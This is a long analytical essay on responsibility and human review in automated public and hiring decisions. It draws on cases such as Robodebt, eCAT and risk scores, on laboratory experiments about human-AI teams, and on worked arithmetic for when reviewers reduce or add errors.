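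That describes the incentive fairly, but Workday's argument is the better of the two. Unlike a chatbot, an employer can pay compensation, and an employer that sets a cut-off has made a real decision. The gap in responsibility appears when the employer cannot explain the scores and the vendor denies having decided anything. Courts can close it by holding both responsible, as the rulings so far in the Workday case would allow.

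Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, named the third gap the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that in many automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Operators misread the situation, and many accounts of the accident focused on their error. Elish found a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of an Air France jet into the Atlantic. The autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

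The pilots and operators did make mistakes, but Elish objects that they were still held responsible even though automation had limited their control. The legal scholar Ben Green similarly argues that human review can shield agencies from blame.

Not everyone who is blamed is in a moral crumple zone. An aged care assessor could not change the funding level, so blaming her for it is unfair unless she entered something wrong. Ryan Kilmer, the Kentucky detective whom Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing over a face recognition match, could have looked for other evidence before he signed the criminal complaint. McDonald's case is less clear. He could not stop DOGE in practice, and the government told the court that he had made the final decision. But he led the agency and let DOGE use his name, so he has more to answer for than a junior employee would.

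### Policy inside the claims software

About 3 million people a year were making initial disability claims to the US Social Security Administration (SSA) when it introduced eCAT, its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool. The law sets out five steps for deciding these claims:

1. Is the person already doing substantial paid work?
2. Is their impairment severe?
3. Does it match or equal one on an official list?
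4. If not, could they still do their old job?
5. If not, could they do any other job?

An examiner answers questions on a series of screens, and each answer determines which questions come next. The software then produces a written explanation, which becomes the agency's official reason for the decision and part of the record that judges see on appeal.

Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that this arrangement can change policy without anyone noticing. If the screens leave out a line of reasoning that the law permits, examiners won't use it, and a judge reading the explanation can't tell that it was missing. His example is version 9.0 of eCAT, which blocked examiners from "inadvertently" using one of the agency's rules to settle a claim. SSA made this change in the software without amending the regulation.

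This is weak evidence that the Social Security Administration (SSA) changed its policy. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake, and software that stops examiners from misapplying a rule enforces existing policy. Examiners also have some room for their own reasoning. In an archived instruction, SSA told them to use a text box to explain how they had treated claimants close to an age cut-off.

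Talbert's stronger example is from immigration. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment to recommend whether to detain people, and the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. He cites a study estimating that this cut releases by half. If the agency had announced the change as a written rule, it would have had to consider whether the law required public notice and comment.

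He would require a software update to go through that process only where officials must use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, where the design limits reasoning that the law allows, and where the results enter the record that courts review. Even then, he would exempt small changes to screens and thresholds. This is a sensible limit, although a small change to a threshold can matter a great deal. In Kentucky, the cut-off score alone determined which defendants the state recommended for release without money bail.

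### Is there a true responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that learning machines create a deeper problem than organisations passing the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. Programmers of older machines could do this, at least in principle, but a learning system develops its behaviour from data, so neither its maker nor its user can foresee everything it will do. Matthias concluded that for some harms nobody would be responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

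Others see the supposed responsibility gap as an excuse. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability, along with the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that none seems responsible for it. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that we can still hold people responsible in several ways when a machine behaves unexpectedly. A company that could not have foreseen an error may still have to explain it and repair the harm.

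The dispute depends largely on what a person has to foresee. Imagine an agency that checks 10,000 honest claimants with software that wrongly flags 5% of them. It cannot predict who will be flagged, but it can predict roughly 500 false accusations:

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

An organisation that uses an automated system with no way to catch its errors is responsible for that choice. Most of the cases in the table are of this kind. Robodebt used no machine learning, and officials had legal advice against income averaging. Fox could not have guessed that ChatGPT would link the plastics industry to DEI, but he could have read the answer and seen that it made no sense.

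Matthias's argument is stronger for harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated after careful testing. Even then, the law can make an organisation pay without proof of fault, as it does for some defective products, but there may be nobody who deserves blame. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that people who want to punish someone may pick a scapegoat. The scapegoat would most likely be an operator of the kind Elish describes.

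### False matches and wrong risk scores

Perception systems leave some of the same gaps, but the person affected has a better chance of proving the mistake. Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee. A defendant with a wrong "high risk" score usually has no such evidence. Suppose a tool gives him a 30% risk of committing a crime, and he is released and commits none. Even if the score was right, about 70 out of 100 people with that score would commit no crime, so his record does not show that the score was wrong. If the judge jails him, he has no chance to show how he would have behaved.

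He would need records of many similar people who were released. Out of 100 people with a true risk of 30%, about 30 should commit a crime, with a standard deviation of:

√(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6

If only 20 did, the tool probably overstates the risk, because a number that low would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if its estimate were right. Few defendants can get such records, and those records would show only that the tool is wrong on average. A wrong fact in the file is easier to contest, at least where the points are public, as with the PSA.

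Proving a false match does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for it. Porcha Woodruff was innocent and still lost her suit, because the court considered the officer's judgement, asking whether there was probable cause. People also can't contest a search if court papers disclose it only through a phrase such as "investigative tools". Police forces can shift responsibility to each other, much as vendors and customers do. West Fargo's chief, for example, left the decision to the agency receiving the match. Whoever sets the similarity threshold decides how many innocent lookalikes become suspects, usually without any public procedure.

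### Does software at least leave a record?

Defenders of automation can reply that the reasons for human decisions can be hidden too. A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation by writing "flight risk", and a manager may not know why she disliked an applicant. Software at least records its inputs and outputs.

Good evidence supports this. In the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), users reported that eCAT produced thorough explanations and made it hard to miss a step. In a second report that year, the Inspector General's office found that eCAT had led to better documented decisions and helped the offices that hear appeals. In the grants case, Fox's spreadsheet let the court compare each project with the reason for calling it DEI. If two men had skimmed the same descriptions instead, they might have left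 only a list of names.

But a record can misrepresent how an examiner decided. At one state agency, the inspectors found that in offices without proper training, most examiners decided the claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards. Their explanations did not always include the full reasons. An examiner writing by hand could also decide first and explain later, but a standard form may make an invented sequence of reasoning look more convincing.

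The record is also of little use to people who can't see it. DOGE's letters told grant holders that their projects no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and did not mention ChatGPT. The government then gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none of them mentioned it either. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, has since published exhibits including the lists of grants to cancel and to keep. Most people who lose a benefit have no such organisation to sue on their behalf. The Social Security Administration does not publish eCAT's data, citing privacy or security, according to its catalogue entry *Electronic Case Analysis Tool* (2020). Medical files should stay private, but an agency can still publish the questions on the screens and its changes to them.

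*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) argues that courts and legislatures lack the capacity and insight to govern such systems from outside, and that agencies need internal rules. The grants case is partly evidence against this, since an outside court did establish what had happened. But that took a year of litigation. In NEH's usual internal process, experts and an advisory council review each grant application individually, and they would have noticed much sooner that the Boston Pops had been labelled DEI.

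## When human review improves decisions and when it does not

Justin Fox, who used ChatGPT to sort the humanities grants, was in effect a human reviewer. He had the authority to ignore ChatGPT's answers, but he was looking for grants to cancel and had little reason to look for mistakes. An argument for human review therefore has to identify something that the reviewer will do and the software won't. Supporters of review usually name five such things.

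### Five arguments for review

A reviewer may know something that the software doesn't. Allegheny County's call workers had heard the caller's account and could open the family's records, and they compensated for many of the tool's faulty scores. In a trial of algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State University, which Lee and colleagues summarise, researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly used facts from outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. But extra facts help only a reviewer who can tell which ones matter. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had extra facts and still chose worse than the risk score. The advantage disappears when the reviewer looks only at the software's result, as Cigna's doctors did when they rejected claims without opening the files.

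Somebody also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. In Virginia, judges who saw risk scores at sentencing were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy, and a risk score measures only the risk. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of the decision, but not necessarily to let each judge weigh youth for herself. Virginia's legislature could tell every court how much weight to give youth. If judges decide alone, two defendants with the same record can receive different sentences from different judges. Letting a judge decide is easier to defend when no rule could anticipate the harm, for example when a night in jail would leave a defendant's children alone at home.

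The cases best support the argument that people need a way to contest decisions. A person can ask about a deposit and learn that it was for a funeral, which the South African bank check can't detect. In the Dutch litigation over permanent removals, the appeal court was convinced by Uber's review only for the driver whom an employee had interviewed. The argument requires a reviewer who will listen when somebody objects, and who gets involved before the decision takes effect if the harm would be hard to undo. It doesn't require a reviewer for every decision.

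Human review can also be defended without claiming that reviewers make fewer mistakes. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that individual justice means assessing a case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A statistical model can only generalise, so it gives a court no basis for treating defendants with the same score differently. Adding another fact to the model, such as remorse, would only sort defendants into smaller groups.

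In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues against a general right to one. He finds that none of four possible grounds justifies it in general: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, individual treatment, and the wider effects of machine decisions on society. An agency can provide reasons and a hearing without having a person make the first decision, and people generalise too. A judge who distrusts a defendant because he reminds her of an earlier one is also reasoning from past cases, but from far fewer than a machine uses. Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

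Binns and Huq disagree less than their titles suggest, because Binns's argument applies to decisions that require moral judgement or attention to circumstances. People with false Robodebt debts needed a calculation that used the right payslips, and a correct program could have given them what they were legally entitled to. Deciding how much help an older person should get at home requires judgement, so Binns's argument applies to the Australian assessors who may not depart from the formula.

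The cases give little support to the last argument for human review, that a human decision leaves someone accountable. People such as the Australian assessors were blamed for results they could not change. A reviewer can fairly be held accountable for a file she had the time and authority to correct. But whoever adopted the system is responsible for the choice of proxy, the cut-off and the number of files she has to review, and adding a reviewer can make that person harder to identify.

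### Green's case against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) builds on this last worry to make a general case against current policy. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight, and argues that the three approaches they take all fail. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 relied on officials' discretion to depart from the software's result, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

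Laws that restrict solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can employ somebody to approve the output. Many of these laws offer a review after the decision, but it helps only people with the knowledge and means to ask for it.

Relying on human discretion also fails, because people mostly override algorithms in the wrong cases. Green cites punitive overrides by American judges and a study of live face recognition in London, where police believed the software's matches about three times as often as the matches were right.

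Policies that call for meaningful involvement never define it, but they suggest that reviewers should have authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and consider all the relevant information. Judges already have this authority, but it has not made their overrides accurate. In experiments, explanations have led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to identify its bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

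Green's second objection is that a promise of human review leads people to accept bad systems. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a second opinion. After the first known wrongful arrest from a face search in Detroit, the three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but he and the companies had given them the software.

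He makes a similar criticism of the *Loomis* judgment, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS scores provided that the scores did not determine the sentence. He argues that there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence. This argument is a little too simple, because a score could shift a close decision without being the main reason for it. But he is right that the court relied on judges' discretion to deal with doubts about the tool that judges could not resolve.

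Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification. Some uses, such as face recognition by the police, would be off limits. For the rest, the right division of work would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable:

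| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as research shows a benefit |

If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. It would then keep monitoring the staff as they used it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency put the system into use. Green models this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

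Amsterdam did something close to this when it piloted Smart Check and then dropped it. Robodebt shows how the approval stage can fail, because the proposal that Cabinet approved had left out averaging. Approval means little if the people voting have false information. A council that had approved twenty systems could also become as complacent as any reviewer.

Green's evidence is stronger for people making quick decisions about risk scores than for experienced staff who have their own information. He mentions Allegheny's call workers as an exception, and the later trial in Colorado suggests another. His demand that agencies test the reviewer as well as the algorithm doesn't depend on how common such exceptions are.

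### What the experiments found

Much of the evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from laboratory experiments. In 2019 Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone and could not tell which of its predictions were accurate. They were also more willing to follow the score when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

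A later experiment by the same pair, with 2,140 participants, examined how people weigh risk against other considerations. In a simulated government loan scheme, seeing a risk score made people more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The score can therefore improve a reviewer's forecast and also change how much she cares about risk relative to the programme's other aims. That weakens the argument that she will supply the values while the software supplies the facts.

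In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether human monitors correct the worst mistakes. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. They could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and were told that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

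Participants chose the model more often when they could adjust its recommendations, about 73% of the time compared with 66%, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were least likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. Most participants still believed that a person should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions.

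The monitors had no information about a pupil beyond what the model used. If a pupil with an unpromising profile came near the top, a low prediction would have looked reasonable. This explains why the monitors did not find the largest errors, but not why they corrected them less often than small ones. They also received no feedback, as happens with many public decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). So when the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person usually made performance worse.

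In one set of experiments, the researchers used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, for example, would struggle to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from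 the start, and their average result was positive but could easily be due to chance.

Most of those experiments predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. Across 420 papers, they again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results, as was having the AI give explanations. Explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. These are patterns across studies, so other features of the experiments could explain them. The comparison with the better performer uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also excluded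 simple predictive models, so the new figures provide little evidence about bail scores.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, fairly criticises the empirical work for relying largely on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. An experienced official differs from an online volunteer in ways that could matter, including having training, colleagues and a reputation to lose.

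Lee and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on such officials, at a selective American university in 2022. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each of 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among these, applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could be due to chance.

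The admissions officers evidently did not follow the score mechanically. The university had presented it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point, which the data can't rule out, would change an applicant's chance by a quarter. Officers who ignored the score completely would also have produced this result. And because there is no correct list of whom to admit, the experiment cannot show whether the officers' independence from the score led to better decisions.

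### Counting the errors

Human review reduces the number of mistakes only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A careful reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions removes 300 errors and adds 190, leaving 390. A less careful reviewer who corrects only 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses the same 2% removes 150 and adds 190, leaving 540, which is more than the software made without review.

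In general, review reduces the number of errors when:

share of errors caught × software's error rate > share of correct decisions reversed × (1 − software's error rate)

With these figures, a reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the errors to reduce the total number of errors (0.02 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05), which means that more than half of all reversals have to be right. The careful reviewer meets this threshold, since 300 of her 490 reversals are right (61%), but the other reviewer does not, with 150 right out of 340 (44%).

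Human review is less likely to improve decisions when the software is more accurate. If the developer cuts the errors from 500 to 200, the careful reviewer corrects 120 of them but wrongly changes 196 correct decisions. She now adds more errors than she removes, even though she is as good at her job as before. She would have to catch 98% of the software's errors to offset the ones she introduces. An agency that improves its algorithm and keeps the same review process could therefore lose part of the improvement.

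Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose all 10,000 decisions refuse somebody a benefit, and a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment. The less careful reviewer prevents 150 × 3 = 450 units of harm and causes 190, so his review is worthwhile even though it increases the total number of errors. If a wrongful payment were instead twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, the careful reviewer would prevent 300 units of harm and cause 380. Whether review is worthwhile can therefore depend on a value judgement about which errors are worse, as well as on the error rates.

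Checking 10,000 files costs $100,000 at ten minutes a file and $60 an hour. The careful reviewer reduces the number of errors by 110, so removing each error costs about $900. That is little to spend on preventing an error that would put someone in jail, but a lot when the error concerns a $50 laboratory test.

Few agencies know the rates that go into this calculation. For a perception task, they can measure these rates by checking a sample of files against the correct answers. For a forecast, they have to compare outcomes across many cases, ideally by randomising which cases get a review or a score, as Dane County did.

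### What a reviewer needs

To catch errors, a reviewer needs information that distinguishes a wrong decision from a right one. This can be the original evidence, such as the probe photograph, or facts the software never had, such as the caller's account. A reviewer who only rechecks the software's inputs will find little besides arithmetic mistakes.

She also needs time to use it. Suppose the careful reviewer can read only half the files and approves the rest unread. She now catches 30% of the errors and spoils only 1% of the correct decisions, so she removes 150 errors and adds 95. This is better than skimming all the files, because she may then still spoil 2% of the correct decisions, which would do net harm.

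Human review has no effect if the reviewer lacks the authority to change the decision. An Australian aged care assessor may notice every wrong classification but cannot override any of them. Reviewers can also have formal authority that is weak in practice, for instance if approving the software's answer takes one click but rejecting it requires a page of reasons and a conversation with a manager.

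Incentives determine whether a reviewer uses her authority to overrule the algorithm. If a Medicare contractor keeps a share of what it saves, it profits from wrongful denials. People who would lose nothing by agreeing with a biased recommendation mostly agree with it, as participants in the résumé experiment did.

Reviewers improve through feedback. In the laboratory studies of criminal risk that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people predicted considerably worse when they did not find out immediately whether they had been right. Courts, employers and welfare offices seldom provide even delayed feedback, and the feedback reviewers do get is often one-sided. A judge may hear about the people she wrongly released but not the people she needlessly detained, so if she adjusts to what she hears, she will become stricter even if she was not too lenient.

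A reviewer usually needs all of these. Allegheny's call workers had most of them, whereas the hiring managers who overruled the job test had information and authority but little feedback.

### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers are commonly shown the software's answer and asked to confirm or change it. Catalonia's prison service does this with RisCanvi, which rates inmates' risk of reoffending. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) suspected that the rating acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they tested having people decide before seeing the software's answer.

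In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and assessed whether each defendant was guilty. A fictitious AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Half the participants saw the AI's assessment before making their own judgement, and half saw it afterwards. The incorrect assessment reduced accuracy more when people saw it first.

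Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, by Green and Chen, people who estimated a defendant's risk before seeing the score, and could then revise their estimate, were more accurate than those who saw the score first or never saw it. In the other, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion were less likely to follow it, though some still did.

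Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer take longer and may become too attached to their own answer. In another experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw the prediction of a program that was right 68% of the time. They seldom changed their minds. This protects reviewers from the program's errors but also keeps them from correcting their own, so deciding first suits tasks that they do well unaided. Someone whose accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews is close to chance would do better to start from the AI's answer.

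### Planted errors and published override rates

An agency can test how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known errors into their regular work. Airports do this in baggage screening, where software inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag and the screener learns at once whether she missed it. This also gives her feedback and a reason to stay alert on days when no bag contains a real weapon.

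A welfare office could test a reviewer by planting 50 wrong decisions among several thousand files. If she catches 30, her catch rate is about 60%, although with only 50 planted errors it could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The office would also need to include files it knows are correct, to see how many she wrongly changes. It would have to remove all the test files before anyone acted on them. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make her look better than she is.

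Planting errors to test reviewers works best when a correct answer exists. The office can't plant a wrong forecast about a family, because nobody knows what will happen to the family, but it can plant a wrong input, such as a record with four earlier reports deleted. Allegheny's software fault introduced roughly this kind of error by accident.

Publishing how often reviewers override the software is simpler, but an override rate doesn't show whether they review cases well. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer would override 5% of its decisions, but so would someone who reversed every twentieth decision without reading the file. Officials using RisCanvi disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, even though just 18% of the inmates it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. They may have been rubber-stamping its ratings, but these figures don't prove it, because the 3.2%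 presumably covers inmates at every level of risk, and a prison could reasonably treat an 18% chance of a serious crime as high.

Under European and British guidance, a process may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too routinely. Green thinks this encourages overrides for their own sake, and that an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or dropped. A very low override rate is still a reason to look at how the review works. To learn whether overrides help, an agency would have to publish the reasons for them and how the decisions turned out. Green also suggests checking overrides for racial disparities.

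### Limiting the number of overrides

If overrides are often mistaken, an agency might allow each reviewer only a few. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model how someone should use a limited supply. Their example is a caseworker who allocates places in housing for homeless people. The standard rule gives the place to the household in greatest need, but another household might benefit more from it. Each time, the caseworker can follow the rule or spend one of her overrides. The best policy is:

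override if the gain now > the expected value of keeping the override for later

Suppose a reviewer has one override and two decisions left. Half the time an override would achieve nothing, and otherwise the gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, so it averages 10. Saving the override for the last decision is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, and she should use it today only for a gain above 5. With three decisions left, the threshold rises to about 7.8, because she has two more chances to find a large gain.

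How quickly a reviewer with a limited number of overrides should use them depends on how much the gains from overriding vary between cases, not on their average size. She has little reason to wait if most gains are similar, but if most are small and one family in a hundred would be in serious danger under the standard rule, she should save overrides for that family.

In records from homelessness services in St Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of decisions most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Caseworkers were also more likely to depart from it in favour of a type of housing when places of that type had just come free. Staff schedules could explain the timing, but if caseworkers use up their discretion early, a family that arrives on a Friday in the last month of the financial year is less likely to get an exception, for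 no good reason.

The study does not test whether limiting overrides improves decisions. A limit forces reviewers to choose their strongest cases, which would help when managers overrule a job test on a hunch. It would do harm after a software fault like Allegheny's, when far more decisions than usual need correcting. A sensible limit would therefore allow supervisors to grant more overrides, and supervisors would treat a sudden rise in demand for them as a sign of a software fault.

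### Sending people the doubtful cases

Reviewers can also do more good by checking the decisions most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, the software might flag 2,000 doubtful decisions that contain 300 of the errors. If the careful reviewer checks only these, she corrects 180 errors and wrongly changes 34 of the 1,700 correct decisions, a net reduction of 146 errors. Checking all 10,000 achieved a net reduction of 110 at five times the cost. Doubtful cases are harder, so she may wrongly change more of the correct decisions. Even if she changes 5% of them, or 85, she removes a net 95 errors for $20,000, about $210 each.

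The Swedish mammography trial gave a second radiologist only the highest-risk images. How much reviewing this saves depends on how well the software identifies the cases it may get wrong, which a buyer can't infer from its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems, built for tasks other than decisions about people, whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

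A decision can warrant doubt even when the model's confidence is high. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, looks for decisions that depend on a person's sex, race or age. His method rescores each applicant as a member of the most favoured group, then ranks the decisions by how much the score changes. On census data that stood in for job applications, reviewing the top 5% of decisions reached 55% of the people whose rejection the rescoring would have reversed, compared with 6% when he chose files by group membership. These figures make the method look better than it is, because the same rescoring both identifies the harmed applicants and ranks the decisions. The method also misses any proxy it was not set up to check. Still, it would give a reviewer a reason to open a particular file, which Amsterdam's staff lacked.

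Software can be wrong in cases it treats as certain, and reviewers who see only the doubtful cases will miss those errors. Robodebt's formula returned an exact debt, with no sign of doubt, for someone who owed nothing. In the example, the 8,000 decisions that nobody checks still contain 200 errors. If the agency also has someone thoroughly investigate a random 400 of them, she should find about ten errors. Correcting those ten makes little difference, but the agency learns that roughly one in 40 of its unreviewed decisions is wrong. If she found 30 or 40 instead, the agency would learn that the software uses the wrong criteria to flag doubtful cases.
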